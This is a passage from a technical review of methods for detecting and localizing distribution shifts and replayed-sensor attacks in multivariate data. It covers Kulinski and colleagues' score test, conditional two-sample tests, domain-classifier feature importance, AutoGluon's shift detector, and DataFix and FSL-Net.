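Localization needs more data than detection. A normal distribution over 25 features has 350 means, variances and covariances to estimate, and 200 readings is a small sample for that. Kulinski and colleagues suggest 500 readings as a starting point. Detection was quick at every window size, with an average delay of at most 3.33 steps, or about 170 readings.

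The drop in detection precision with large windows could come from how alarms on mixed windows are counted, rather than from more false alarms on clean data. A window of 1,000 contains both clean and attacked readings for about 20 steps, and only attacked readings for about 20 more. If alarms on mixed windows count as false, precision would be near one half even with no alarms on clean windows.

### Results on real time series

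Kulinski and colleagues also tested the method on household energy use, on gas sensors in a home, and on daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US states and cities. Each trial compared two neighbouring stretches of a series, and half the trials included a simulated attack on one feature. To reduce dependence over time, they analysed the changes between successive values.

With the plain bootstrap, the method raised an alarm in every trial on all three datasets, whether or not there was an attack. Real processes drift, so neighbouring stretches of data normally differ, and resampling single readings from the pool hides how much. Kulinski and colleagues therefore tried a time-aware bootstrap, which takes many pairs of neighbouring stretches from clean data and sets the thresholds from the differences within those pairs.

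They used the time-aware bootstrap with a normal model and with a deep density model. The deep model repeatedly rotates the data and reshapes each feature until the data look normally distributed, a procedure called iterative Gaussianization. The table gives precision / recall in per cent. For the "shuffled" rows, they put the readings in random order, which removes the drift but keeps the dependence between features.

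| Data | Detection, normal | Detection, deep | Localization, normal | Localization, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 17 / 9 | 55 / 63 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 |
| Gas | 11 / 2 | 22 / 5 | 11 / 2 | 11 / 2 |
| COVID-19 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Energy, shuffled | 75 / 96 | 78 / 94 | 75 / 96 | 64 / 77 |
| Gas, shuffled | 76 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 57 / 75 | 69 / 70 |
| COVID-19, shuffled | 75 / 83 | 76 / 66 | 41 / 45 | 36 / 31 |

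In the original time order, the method with a normal model missed at least 91% of the attacks on every dataset. The deep model had 63% recall on the energy data but only 55% precision. With equal numbers of attacked and clean trials, this implies false alarms in about 51% of the clean ones. The COVID-19 data were an odd choice for this test because interpolation had turned each daily count into 48 half-hourly values.

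On shuffled data, the method found most attacks, but false alarms were still common. The normal model's precision of about 75% implies an alarm in 28% to 32% of clean trials, compared with the intended 5%. The deep model reduced this to about 2% on the gas data but only to 27% on the energy data. It was also worse than the normal model at finding the attacked feature in the energy and COVID-19 data.

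These results suggest the method is useful when successive readings are nearly independent and conditions are stable. They give no reason to trust it on a drifting process. Kulinski and colleagues propose that density models that include time might solve this problem, but they did not test any.

### Objections and replies

According to the conference's record for Kulinski and colleagues, all four referees supported publication, and the meta-reviewer counted the problem formulation as a contribution in itself. The referees also raised several objections.

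In the simulations with one attacked sensor, the false discovery rate, or the share of alarms that were wrong, was 7% at a mutual information of 0.2 and 39% at 0.01. Kulinski et al. set a 5% significance level for the detection stage and state that the localization stage has no explicit level. The false discovery rate also depends on how common attacks are. Half of the simulated trials contained one, and if attacks were rare, most alarms would be false even at a 5% level.

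Another referee objected that flexible density models need large samples, which could reduce the power of the test. In response to the reviews, Kulinski and colleagues added the experiments with deep models. Two referees said these made the paper stronger, but the one who had raised the objection did not change their evaluation. The results on real data partly support the objection, since the deep model was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the normal one.

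The localization stage has problems that more data would not solve. It always reports k features, however many the attacker controls, and Kulinski and colleagues leave estimating that number to future work. It also compares raw statistics across features, although these depend on each feature's units. Recording a sensor in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its readings by 10 and divides its statistic by 100. Standardizing the features, as Kulinski and colleagues did with the real data, removes this problem but not a related one.

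Suppose sensors 1 and 3 measure the vibration of two independent machines. Sensor 2 stands between them and reads 0.6·x₁ + 0.7·x₃ plus noise with variance 0.15, so all three sensors have variance 1. If an attacker replays sensor 1, the exact statistics are 16.3 for sensor 1, 32.0 for sensor 2 and 15.7 for sensor 3. With k = 1, the method picks sensor 2, no matter how much data it has. Yet we can tell from the data that sensor 2 was not replayed, because its readings still correlate with sensor 3's. Its statistic is largest because the other two sensors predict it very accurately, which makes its score steep. Multiplying each statistic by the feature's conditional variance under p would correct for this, but sensors 1 and 2 would then tie at 4.8.

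Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls several correlated sensors can also defeat the method. If the controlled sensors depend on each other but not on the rest, replaying them together leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In the example with three equally correlated sensors, replaying sensors 2 and 3 together produces the same joint distribution as replaying sensor 1 alone. Sensor 1 would again have the largest statistic, 78.5, and the operator would inspect the only sensor the attacker doesn't control.

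The bootstrap does not give a guarantee for single features either, because pooling the samples simulates the hypothesis that nothing has changed, p = q. Testing whether one feature's conditional is unchanged requires a threshold that remains valid when other features have shifted. Barrabés and colleagues later replaced the density models with a classifier that they retrain as they remove suspicious features.

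### Newer tests of equal conditional distributions

Statisticians have recently developed tests for Kulinski and colleagues' hypothesis, with x_j as the response and x_−j as the covariates. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that such tests cannot work without assumptions. If the data are continuous and a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below α for every pair of distributions with equal conditionals, its power is at most α against every alternative. Roughly, this is because no two data points share exactly the same x_−j, so a conditional distribution that varies abruptly with x_−j could look like a difference between the samples.

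Testing p = q does not have this problem, because a permutation test is valid without assumptions about p. So detection is possible even where localization needs assumptions, such as that conditional distributions vary smoothly.

Lee and colleagues offer two general solutions. One treats the sample label as a random variable and tests whether x_j is independent of the label given x_−j. Any test of conditional independence will do, after a small correction for the fixed sample sizes. The other solution adapts the C2ST. Weight each query point by

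p(x_−j) / q(x_−j)

so that the weighted query sample has the same distribution of x_−j as the reference sample. If the conditional of x_j is unchanged, every classifier then has a weighted accuracy of one half. The user has to estimate the weights, and very large weights can make the test unreliable.

Several other tests fit the problem less well:

- Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, require only that their generative models eventually learn the right distribution, however slowly. But their test needs two responses for every covariate value, whereas reference and query readings come from different moments.
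- The resampling test in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) assumes that the covariates have the same distribution in both samples. This is true of x_−j if sensor j is the only one under attack, but not when the user tests its neighbours.
- *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) has guarantees for finite samples and can show at which covariate values the samples differ. In its basic form it compares conditional averages, so it could miss a change in spread.

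Jin and colleagues also explain why a joint MMD test is no substitute. They proved that, with a common type of kernel, as the number of covariates grows, the MMD between the joint distributions approaches a constant times the MMD between the response's marginal distributions. A replay leaves the response's marginal distribution unchanged, so the joint MMD shrinks towards zero when there are many sensors. In one of their simulations, the joint test had no useful power with 200 or more covariates.

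*Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows the distribution of the covariates to differ between the two samples. For feature j, the user trains one model on each sample to generate x_j from the covariates x_−j. Each model then generates x_j from the other sample's covariates, and the test compares the generated values with those observed in that sample. The errors of the two models largely cancel under the null hypothesis, so each model's error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). A bootstrap provides the test's threshold.

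*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) gives a test that uses neither the generation nor the bootstrap. For feature j, the test works as follows.

1. For each data point, draw a noise value z₀ and choose a random position z on the line from z₀ to x_j, a fraction t of the way along.
2. Train one network on the pooled samples to predict the displacement x_j − z₀ from t, z and x_−j.
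3. Train another network to predict the sample label from the same inputs.
4. On held-out points, multiply the two networks' prediction errors.

If the conditional distributions are equal, knowing the label does not help predict the displacement, and the product averages zero for every input. Zhu and Zhao proved that the converse holds under regularity conditions. They combine the products into a statistic that is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, so a formula gives the p-value.

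They compared their test with two versions of Gao and colleagues' test and with Hu and Lei's 2024 test, which estimates density ratios. The table shows rejection rates in per cent at level 0.05, with 100 covariates, a single response and 2,000 points per sample. The covariate distributions always differed between the two samples.

| Change in the response, given the covariates | Zhu and Zhao | Gao and colleagues, two versions | Hu and Lei |
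|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean experiment) | 5.6 | 2.4 and 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 62.4 | 3.2 and 5.4 | 32.2 |
| None (variance experiment) | 6.4 | 6.8 and 3.4 | 47.4 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 58.4 | 50.8 and 26.8 | 48.0 |

Zhu and Zhao's test had the most power against both changes. Hu and Lei's 48.0% in the last row is weak evidence that their test detects the change, because it rejected almost as often when nothing had changed. Gao and colleagues' test detected the change in variance better with three responses than with one, but testing one feature at a time involves only one response.

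Of these tests, Zhu and Zhao's is the best candidate to replace the top-k rule. An operator could run it once for each sensor and apply a Bonferroni correction. This would produce a list whose length depends on the data, and would approximately control the chance of including any sensor whose full conditional has not changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses hypothesis tests in both stages of a method that explains why a model's performance has dropped.

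With two-fold cross-fitting, the replacement would require 100 trained networks for 25 sensors, while the score statistic needs two fitted normal distributions and their bootstrap copies. Zhu and Zhao's theory also assumes independent data points and covariates that cover the same range in both samples, so the test would not solve the problem of drifting time series. Even a perfect test of full conditionals would flag all three sensors in the equal-correlation example, so the operator would still need a way to rank them.

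## Reading feature importance from a domain classifier

Testing every full conditional requires fitting models for every feature. A more common approach, which takes less computation, is to train one domain classifier and check which features it relies on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggested reading a linear model's weights, a random forest's feature importances or the first-layer filters of a neural network. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, generalized this approach by training a classifier to separate the data from before and after a change, then explaining the classifier with any existing method. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) contrasts such explanations with methods that examine one feature at a time.

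A feature's importance describes the classifier, though. A classifier can rely on a feature that has not shifted and ignore one that has.

### How the attributions work

In a linear classifier, the weight of a feature is the change in the logit when that feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. In a domain classifier, this weight estimates how fast the log density ratio changes as the feature increases.

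Random forests usually provide an impurity importance for each feature. If a share π of the training points in a branch are query points, the branch's Gini impurity is 2π(1 − π), which is ½ for an even mix and 0 for a branch with only one kind of point. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all splits on that feature, averaged over the trees. It measures how much the feature helped separate the training points.

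Permutation importance works with any classifier. Let A be its accuracy or AUC on held-out points, and let A_k be the result after shuffling the values of feature j across those points for the k-th time. With K shuffles,

importance of j = A − (1/K) Σ_k A_k

This measures how much worse the trained classifier performs when the feature no longer matches the rest of its row.

Shapley values come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all sets of other features. If v(S) is the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the features in S, feature j gets

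Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. To explain the classification of a single point, v(S) is the predicted probability instead. With 25 features, the exact calculation requires more than 33 million classifiers. As Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, explain, common versions of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, sample only some of the sets and never retrain. They keep the full classifier and fill in the missing features with values from other data points.

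For neural networks, a saliency map shows the gradient of the output with respect to each input, such as each pixel. The gradient is a local version of a linear classifier's weight. Hinder and colleagues warn that gradients can reflect small irregularities in the classifier that don't affect its decisions. An alternative is a counterfactual, a data point similar to the original that the classifier assigns to the other sample. It shows a complete change instead of a direction, but many counterfactuals may exist, and some may resemble adversarial changes.

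### AutoGluon's shift detector

AutoGluon, the automated machine-learning program that Kübler and colleagues used, includes a shift detector that tests first and then ranks the features.

1. Pool the two samples and hold out 30% of the rows.
2. Train a domain classifier on the rest and compute its AUC on the held-out rows.
3. Shuffle its held-out predictions 1,000 times, without retraining, to get a p-value. Report a shift if this is at most 0.01.
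4. Compute each feature's permutation importance on the held-out rows, using five shuffles by default.
5. If there is a shift, list every feature whose importance has a p-value of at most 0.01.

Step 3 is a valid permutation test if the rows are independent. The p-values in step 5 instead come from a one-sided t-test of whether the average importance over the shuffles is above zero, according to AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.feature_importance* documentation. The documentation wrongly interprets a p-value of 0.01 as a "1% chance that the feature is useless or harmful".

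The t-test also underestimates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for variation between shuffles. If a feature has not shifted and is independent of all the others, its original column is just another random ordering, interchangeable with the five shuffled ones. If the AUC for a random ordering has variance σ², the difference between the original AUC and the average of the five shuffled AUCs has variance σ²(1 + 1/5). The t-test uses σ²/5, which is one-sixth of that.

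If the classifier uses this feature at all, the t-test therefore flags it about 10% of the time at the 1% threshold, or about 21% with ten shuffles. When nothing has shifted, step 3 usually prevents any features from being listed. But if one feature has shifted and the classifier also uses 100 irrelevant ones, about ten of these could be listed too.

AutoGluon's *Covariate Shift Analysis* tutorial compares the training and test parts of a dataset of Titanic passengers. The classifier separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The detector lists two features: the passenger number, with an importance of 0.476, and the passenger's name, with an importance of 0.0002 and a p-value of 0.0083. The passenger number is a row counter that continues from one file to the next. After the user drops it and reruns the detector, the detector finds no shift, although the names are still in the data.

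### Importance for features that have not shifted

The table gives feature importances, in percentage points of accuracy, for ideal classifiers in two examples. The first is the earlier example, in which two features have correlation 0.9 and only the mean of x₁ rises, by 0.5. The ideal classifier is 71.7% accurate. In the second, one feature's mean rises by one standard deviation and the data contain an exact copy of that feature. The ideal classifier averages the two copies and is 69.1% accurate.

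| Feature | Permute it | Drop it and retrain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, shifted | 21.7 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| x₂, unshifted but correlated | 14.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| First copy of a shifted feature | 6.1 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Second copy | 6.1 | 0 | 9.6 |

All three methods give x₂ substantial importance. Shuffling x₂ ruins the classifier's prediction of x₁, and accuracy falls to 57.4%, below the 59.9% that x₁ alone would give.

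Wilming and colleagues derived this effect for a general linear example. Permuting the unshifted feature raises the classifier's squared error by 2α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of the shifted feature, s₁ is its standard deviation and c is the correlation between the two features, so the importance is zero only if the features are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues list eleven popular methods and variants that can give importance to such features, including permutation importance, gradients, counterfactuals and two forms of SHAP. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods performed poorly on data where the correct answer was known.

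Choosing a simple model does not prevent this. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, x₂ is independent of the label y, and x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, yet the model's output is statistically independent of x₂.

These importances still describe the classifier correctly, because it needs x₂. They also agree with Kulinski and colleagues' definition, since the full conditional of x₂ has changed. They are misleading only if a user takes them as evidence that the marginal distribution of x₂ has changed.

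### Copies of a shifted feature

The two copies in the table have the opposite problem. Without its copy, the shifted feature would have a permutation importance of 19.1 points. With the copy, each has an importance of only 6.1 points, because the classifier still gets half the signal from the other. Dropping either copy and retraining does not reduce the classifier's performance, so a user who looked only at that result would conclude that neither matters. A decision tree or a Lasso regression may also use just one of the copies, which then gets all the importance.

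Permuting both copies together gives the full 19.1 points. AutoGluon lets users define such groups, but users have to know which features belong together.

A strongly shifted feature can hide others even when they are not copies of it. Hinder and colleagues point out that one drifting feature is enough to detect drift, but a good explanation should include all of them. In the Titanic example, the row counter alone separates the samples perfectly, so any other shifted feature could have had an importance near zero.

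### Points unlike any real data

Shuffling one feature at a time can create impossible combinations of values, such as retired children or people who finished school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). The training data contains no such points, so the classifier's output for them can be almost anything.

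With the two copies, one classifier could predict "query" when the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 is above ½, and another when x₁ + 1000·(x₁ − x₂) is above ½. Permuting either feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 6.1 points, while permuting x₁ lowers the second's by about 32 points and permuting x₂ by about 6. Since x₁ = x₂ in all real data, the two classifiers always agree on it, so real data cannot show which importances are right.

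*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods mislead when features are correlated and the learning method is flexible. In its test case, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. The first five features have equal weights, so they should be equally important, but the first two are correlated with each other. The test case therefore shows how much correlation alone distorts a ranking.

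The usual SHAP shortcut has the same weakness, because it combines values from different data points into artificial ones. Li and Ting propose avoiding artificial points by comparing, for each feature, how common a value is in each class. But when the classes are the true sample labels, this only compares marginal distributions, so it cannot detect a replayed sensor.

Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling instead. They transform each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and transform the result back. If the dependence between the features comes from an underlying normal distribution, the new points have the same distribution as the real data.

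This avoids impossible points but does not solve the other two problems. In the correlated example, the new values of x₂ carry no information about the label beyond what x₁ provides. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 59.9%, so x₂ still has an importance of at least 11.8 points. With exact copies, each feature predicts the other perfectly, so there are no prediction errors to shuffle and both importances are zero.

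### Importance when nothing has shifted

Every attribution method produces a ranking, even if p = q. Suppose a user fits a logistic regression to 2,000 training points with 25 independent, standardized features and no shift. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the largest absolute weight averages about 0.10. A feature whose mean had risen by 0.1 standard deviations would get about the same weight. Forest software often rescales impurity importances to add up to 100%, so their total is the same whether the classifier's accuracy is 50% or 90%.

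Impurity importance also favours features with many distinct values. Suppose there are 200 training points, half from each sample, and no shift, so no feature contains information about the label. A yes-or-no feature allows only one split, which lowers the impurity by about 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025 on average. A feature with a different value for every point lets a tree keep splitting until each leaf contains points from only one sample, which removes the entire initial impurity of 0.5, or 200 times as much. In a real forest, the features compete and the trees may stop earlier, so the ratio is smaller, but the bias is in the same direction.

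### Checks on a ranking

Computing importances on held-out points prevents overfitting from inflating them. In the example with 200 points, permuting the many-valued feature on held-out data would give an importance near zero. A clearly positive held-out importance shows that the feature helps the classifier on new data.

To see how large importances get by chance, the user can shuffle the sample labels, retrain the classifier, recompute all importances, and repeat this many times. This gives each feature its own null distribution, which corrects for the bias of impurity importance toward many-valued features, since they also score highly with shuffled labels. If the importances are on a common scale, the user can instead record the largest one from each run and flag features that exceed 95% of these maxima. When p = q, this limits the chance of flagging any feature to about 5%.

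However, this check, like Kulinski and colleagues' bootstrap, simulates only the case p = q. Passing it shows that a feature's importance is not just noise, but x₂ in the correlated example could also pass, even though it did not shift.

Dropping a feature and retraining the classifier shows whether the other features can replace it. The result is most informative when accuracy falls to chance. For example, if an attacker replays readings from one of three correlated sensors, sensor 1, a classifier trained without sensor 1 has 50% accuracy, while one trained without sensor 2 still has about 76%. Some localization methods repeatedly remove the top features until no shift remains. However, as in any classifier two-sample test (C2ST), a weak classifier can also score 50% even when a shift remains.

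Repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits shows how much the ranking depends on chance in training. If two features keep changing places, they may be near-copies. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because x₂ in the correlated example would rank too high every time. The repeated runs also reuse the same data, so they do not show how much a new sample would change the result.

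Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, checked a feature ranking by comparing the effect of removing top-ranked features with that of removing random ones. They used images of prostate tissue from two acquisition set-ups and converted each image into 3,840 features. They trained a linear domain classifier to tell the set-ups apart using matched images of the same tissue, so biological differences could not explain its success. They then zeroed the features with the largest weights towards the second set-up, which consistently made the remaining features depend less on the set-up and more on whether the patient relapsed. Removing random features had little effect until about 1,000 were removed. This is good evidence that the weights identified features with information about the set-up.

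Removing the top-ranked features improved prediction only slightly. Witte and colleagues trained a model to predict relapse on the first set-up and tested it on four unseen variants. Its average AUC was 0.609 with all features, 0.610 without the top 256 and 0.622 without the top 3,500. A model that used the original features, before the conversion, reached 0.614.

### Explaining a test on medical images

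In January 2026, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, explained a two-sample statistic directly, without training a domain classifier. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. For groups of n and m images with average embeddings μ_X and μ_Y, the statistic is

S = [nm/(n + m)] · ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖²

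They calculate the gradient of S with respect to the network's last layer of image features and use it to draw a heatmap on each image. They also give each image an influence score, which is the amount S falls when they remove that image.

The heatmaps are closely related to those of a domain classifier. The gradient of S with respect to an image's embedding is 2m/(n + m) times μ_X − μ_Y for every image in the first group, and it points in the opposite direction for images in the second. A linear domain classifier with weights μ_X − μ_Y would have gradients along the same line. In real samples the two averages are never exactly equal, so the method can draw heatmaps even when the test finds no difference.

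Javanbakhat and colleagues tested the influence scores on artificial images of shapes, comparing a group of 200 squares with a group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. In the second group, the median score was above zero for the ellipses and below zero for the squares, as it should be. Removing the most influential images also raised the p-value, but this is weak evidence because the score measures how much each image contributes to the statistic. In a comparison of 200 healthy and 200 diseased retinas, scores rose with the severity of the disease, and mild cases often had negative scores. This is better evidence that the scores reflect something medically real, because the pretrained network had not seen the severity grades.

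The evidence for the heatmaps is less quantitative. On squares and ellipses, they highlighted corners and curves. On brain scans, they highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it, but Javanbakhat and colleagues had formed the two groups by hippocampus volume. The scans are a useful check that the method can find a known difference, but they do not show that it can discover an unknown one. Three ways of drawing the heatmaps gave consistent results, but all three use the same network to explain the same statistic, so they could share errors. Comparing two random halves of one group would have shown what the heatmaps look like when there is no difference between the groups.

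### Explaining a shift by a map between the samples

A ranking doesn't show how a feature changed. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, instead look for a simple function that moves reference points to resemble the query sample. Many functions can do this, so they prefer one that moves the points as little as possible, an idea from optimal transport.

They keep T understandable in one of two ways. A k-sparse map changes only k features. The algorithm picks the features with the largest differences in means, then either adds those differences or moves each point's chosen features as the optimal transport solution would. A k-cluster map divides the points into k groups and moves every point in a group by the same amount. To help the user choose k, they measure how much of the shift a map explains:

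PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(reference), query) / W²(reference, query)

where W² is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances.

One study compared men with women in US census data, using age, education and income. The difference in means showed that women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000, and Shapley values for a domain classifier also ranked income first. A map with four clusters showed that the gap was largest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women.

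Results were weaker for online comments with nearly 30,000 word features. With changes limited to ten words, mean shifts explained 2.8% of the difference between comments about women and comments about men, and optimal transport explained 16.8%. For tissue images from five hospitals, the researchers trained a network to redraw an image in another hospital's style, and the redrawn images showed clear differences in staining. They judged a domain classifier's heatmap unhelpful on the same images, but they did not test any of the explanations on users.

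A sparse transport map avoids giving importance to an unshifted neighbour. When x₁ rises by 0.5 and x₂ doesn't change, adding 0.5 to x₁ explains 100% of the shift. But the algorithm's selection step fails on a replayed sensor, because no mean has changed. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, moving only one of them according to the optimal transport solution explains about 75% of the shift, whichever one is moved, so the score can't identify the replayed sensor. The result also depends on the features' units, because the units determine how far a point has to move.

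Kulinski and Inouye warn against reading the maps as causal. If x₁ rises by 0.5 and this causes x₂ to rise by 0.45, a map has to move both features, and x₁ alone explains only 55% of the shift. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) proposes looking for the intervention that would reverse the change. In this example, returning x₁ to its old distribution would also return x₂ to its own, but finding this intervention requires knowing that x₁ causes x₂.

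## Methods that return a set of shifted features

A ranking of features does not determine how many to report. Kulinski and colleagues' method requires the user to supply that number. Several later methods choose it from the data and return a set of features, but few limit how many features in the set did not shift.

### DataFix: removing features until no shift remains

DataFix, which Barrabés and colleagues published in 2023, repeatedly trains a domain classifier and discards the features it relies on most.

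1. Divide the pooled data into five parts. Train a random forest on four parts and test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set.
2. Convert the average balanced accuracy into an estimate D of the total variation distance, which is 2 × accuracy − 1.
3. Rescale the forest's impurity importances so that they add up to 1. Starting with the largest, mark features until their importances add up to at least τD, where τ is a tuning constant. Unmark any feature whose importance is not above the average, 1/d.
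4. Remove the marked features from both samples and return to step 1. Stop when D is at most 0.02, when half the features are gone, or when step 3 marks nothing.
5. Plot D against the number of features removed, smooth the curve, and find its knee, the point after which further removals hardly lower D. Report every feature removed up to that point.

With τ = 0.1 and D = 0.6, step 3 marks features until they hold 6% of the total importance, which may take only one feature. With the same τ and D close to 1, if 200 of 1,000 features have shifted equally, each shifted feature holds at most 0.5% of the importance, so the first round removes at least 20 features. On one image dataset, Barrabés and colleagues found that values of τ above 0.1 saved time but removed some features that had not shifted.

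Retraining after each removal reveals redundant features that a single ranking can miss. In the earlier example, x₁ rises by 0.5 and x₂ follows with a rise of 0.45. An ideal classifier does not use x₂, so if we add six independent features that have not changed, a ranking would place x₂ level with them. The table shows the results of removing one feature per round with an ideal classifier.

| Round | Features in the data | Accuracy | D | Removed |
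|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 59.9% | 0.197 | x₁ |
| 2 | x₂ and the six others | 58.9% | 0.178 | x₂ |
| 3 | the six others | 50% | 0 | none |

Repeated removal can also help when only x₁ rises and x₂ is correlated with it. Both features are important in round 1, but once x₁ is removed, the remaining features match across the two samples and the procedure stops. However, if the forest ranks x₂ first, the procedure removes x₂ and then x₁. Step 5 cannot correct this mistake because it only removes features from the end of the list.

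The cutoff of 0.02 is not a significance test, because its false-positive rate depends on the sample size. With N points in total and no shift left, D has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√N. The smallest dataset in Barrabés and colleagues' experiments has 1,444 points, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.026, so D would exceed the cutoff about 22% of the time. With the largest dataset, which has 70,000 points, D would almost never exceed it.

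DataFix also repairs the features it reports. It deletes their values from the query sample and fills the gaps separately with nearest neighbours, linear regression, and random values from the reference sample. It keeps the version with the lowest estimated total variation distance. If that estimate is still 0.1 or more, it trains new classifiers and replaces the least convincing values with better candidates, mostly from the reference sample. Regression alone can cause a new shift, because replacing each value with a conditional average removes some of the spread. In a test on chemical data, Barrabés and colleagues trained a model on the repaired features only and measured its balanced accuracy on the reference sample. Balanced accuracy was 0.902 after DataFix's repair, 0.871 after regression, and 0.951 with the unaltered data.

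### FSL-Net: learning from simulated shifts

DataFix trains new forests for every pair of datasets. Barrabés and colleagues instead trained FSL-Net, a neural network they introduced in 2025, only once. The network takes two datasets, estimates the probability that each feature has shifted, and lists those with a probability above 0.5.

The first part of FSL-Net summarises each dataset as a table with one row per feature. Some columns contain ordinary statistics, such as the mean, median and histogram. Others come from small networks that process each data point and average the results over the dataset, which lets them capture relations between features. The second part computes the squared differences between the two tables, scales them, and converts them into probabilities. Because the summaries do not depend on the order or number of the data points, one network can process datasets of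 any size.

Barrabés and colleagues trained FSL-Net on 1,350 datasets, most of them from OpenML, a public repository. For each training example, they drew 1,000 to 10,000 points and 8 to 256 features from a dataset, split the points in half, and altered up to 25% of the features in one half. They knew which features they had altered, so they could train the network like any other classifier.

The design may miss some shifts in wide datasets. The networks that capture relations between features use filters that cover at most 75 neighbouring columns. If two sensors hundreds of columns apart stop being correlated, the summaries may not reflect the change. Barrabés and colleagues shuffled the columns during training so that the network would not depend on their order, but this does not widen the filters.

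### The shared benchmark

Barrabés and colleagues tested both methods on the same 12 datasets, which range from 8 features (gas sensors) to 198,473 (dog DNA). They split each dataset into a reference and a query sample, then altered a random 5%, 10% or 25% of the query features. Two of the ten kinds of alteration they used preserve every marginal distribution. One shuffles each altered column separately, and the other, the replay attack, shuffles all the altered columns together.

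The researchers scored the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed features that had been altered) and recall (the share of altered features that the method listed). FSL-Net had the highest mean F1, 0.894, with DataFix close behind. FSL-Net was about 36 times faster on average, not counting its week of training. On health records with 1,227 features, DataFix took up to 13 hours and FSL-Net about two minutes. On two further image datasets, FSL-Net scored higher on CIFAR-10 (0.957 against 0.891) and DataFix scored higher on COIL-100 (0.981 against 0.972).

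The table shows which alterations caused the most trouble. All features were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Methods that did poorly |
|---|---|
| Add or subtract a constant of 0.02 to 0.1 at random | FSL-Net |
| Replace numbers with nearest-neighbour predictions | FSL-Net |
| Replace categories with nearest-neighbour predictions | DataFix |
| Shuffle columns, separately or together | Feature-selection methods based on single features |

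A low score in the two nearest-neighbour rows is not always the method's fault, because good predictions can leave almost no shift to find.

FSL-Net had an advantage on some of the other alterations because Barrabés and colleagues had trained it on similar but not identical ones. For instance, in training they replaced columns with random draws from the reference sample, separately or together, which has nearly the same effect as the two kinds of shuffling used in testing. The benchmark therefore shows that FSL-Net works on new datasets, but it is weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of shift.

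Most of the alterations also change marginal distributions. When Barrabés and colleagues removed the learned summaries and kept only the ordinary statistics, which describe one feature at a time, FSL-Net still had a mean F1 of 0.710. A method can thus have a high average score and still do poorly on replay attacks.

In the 2025 comparison, the methods of Kulinski and colleagues had the advantage of being given the true number of altered features, which FSL-Net and DataFix did not receive. They had performed poorly without it in the 2023 comparison. The 30-hour limit on each run lowered their scores, because an unfinished run received the lowest F1 of any competing method in the same experiment. A slow method's mean F1 therefore partly measures its speed. When Barrabés and colleagues used medians, which did not require filling in missing results, Kulinski and colleagues' methods scored better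 but still lower than FSL-Net.

When given the true number of shifted features, the score statistic was more accurate than DataFix on two of 15 simulated datasets. In both, only the dependence between features changed.

### Kernels with one weight per feature

Another way to select features is to learn how much each one should count in an MMD test. Mitsuzawa and colleagues use the kernel

k(x, z) = exp( −(1/d) Σ_j a_j²·(x_j − z_j)² / s_j² )

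where s_j is a typical distance between two values of feature j and a_j is its weight. A weight of zero removes the feature from the test. Following a 2017 proposal by Sutherland and colleagues, they look for the weights that maximize J = MMD²/σ, the same power criterion that Liu and colleagues used for deep kernels.

Maximizing J does not always remove useless features. If a sensor is stuck at the same value in both samples, its term in the kernel is zero whatever its weight, so the weight stays where it started. Mitsuzawa and colleagues therefore add a Lasso penalty and minimize

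−log J(a) + λ·Σ_j |a_j|

The penalty removes features that differ if λ is too large and leaves in useless ones if λ is too small. Mitsuzawa and colleagues propose two ways to set λ.

The simpler way is to split the data once. For each candidate λ, the user learns the weights on one half and lists the features with large weights. On the other half, the user computes J and runs a permutation test on the listed features without their weights. The user then picks the λ with the highest J among those with a p-value below 0.05. A high J suggests that the list includes the features that matter, and a low p-value suggests that it includes few others, since useless features add noise to an unweighted test.

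The alternative is to aggregate results by repeating this procedure on ten random splits and averaging the weights over all splits and all values of λ. Results with a higher J contribute more to the average, which excludes results with a p-value of 0.05 or above.

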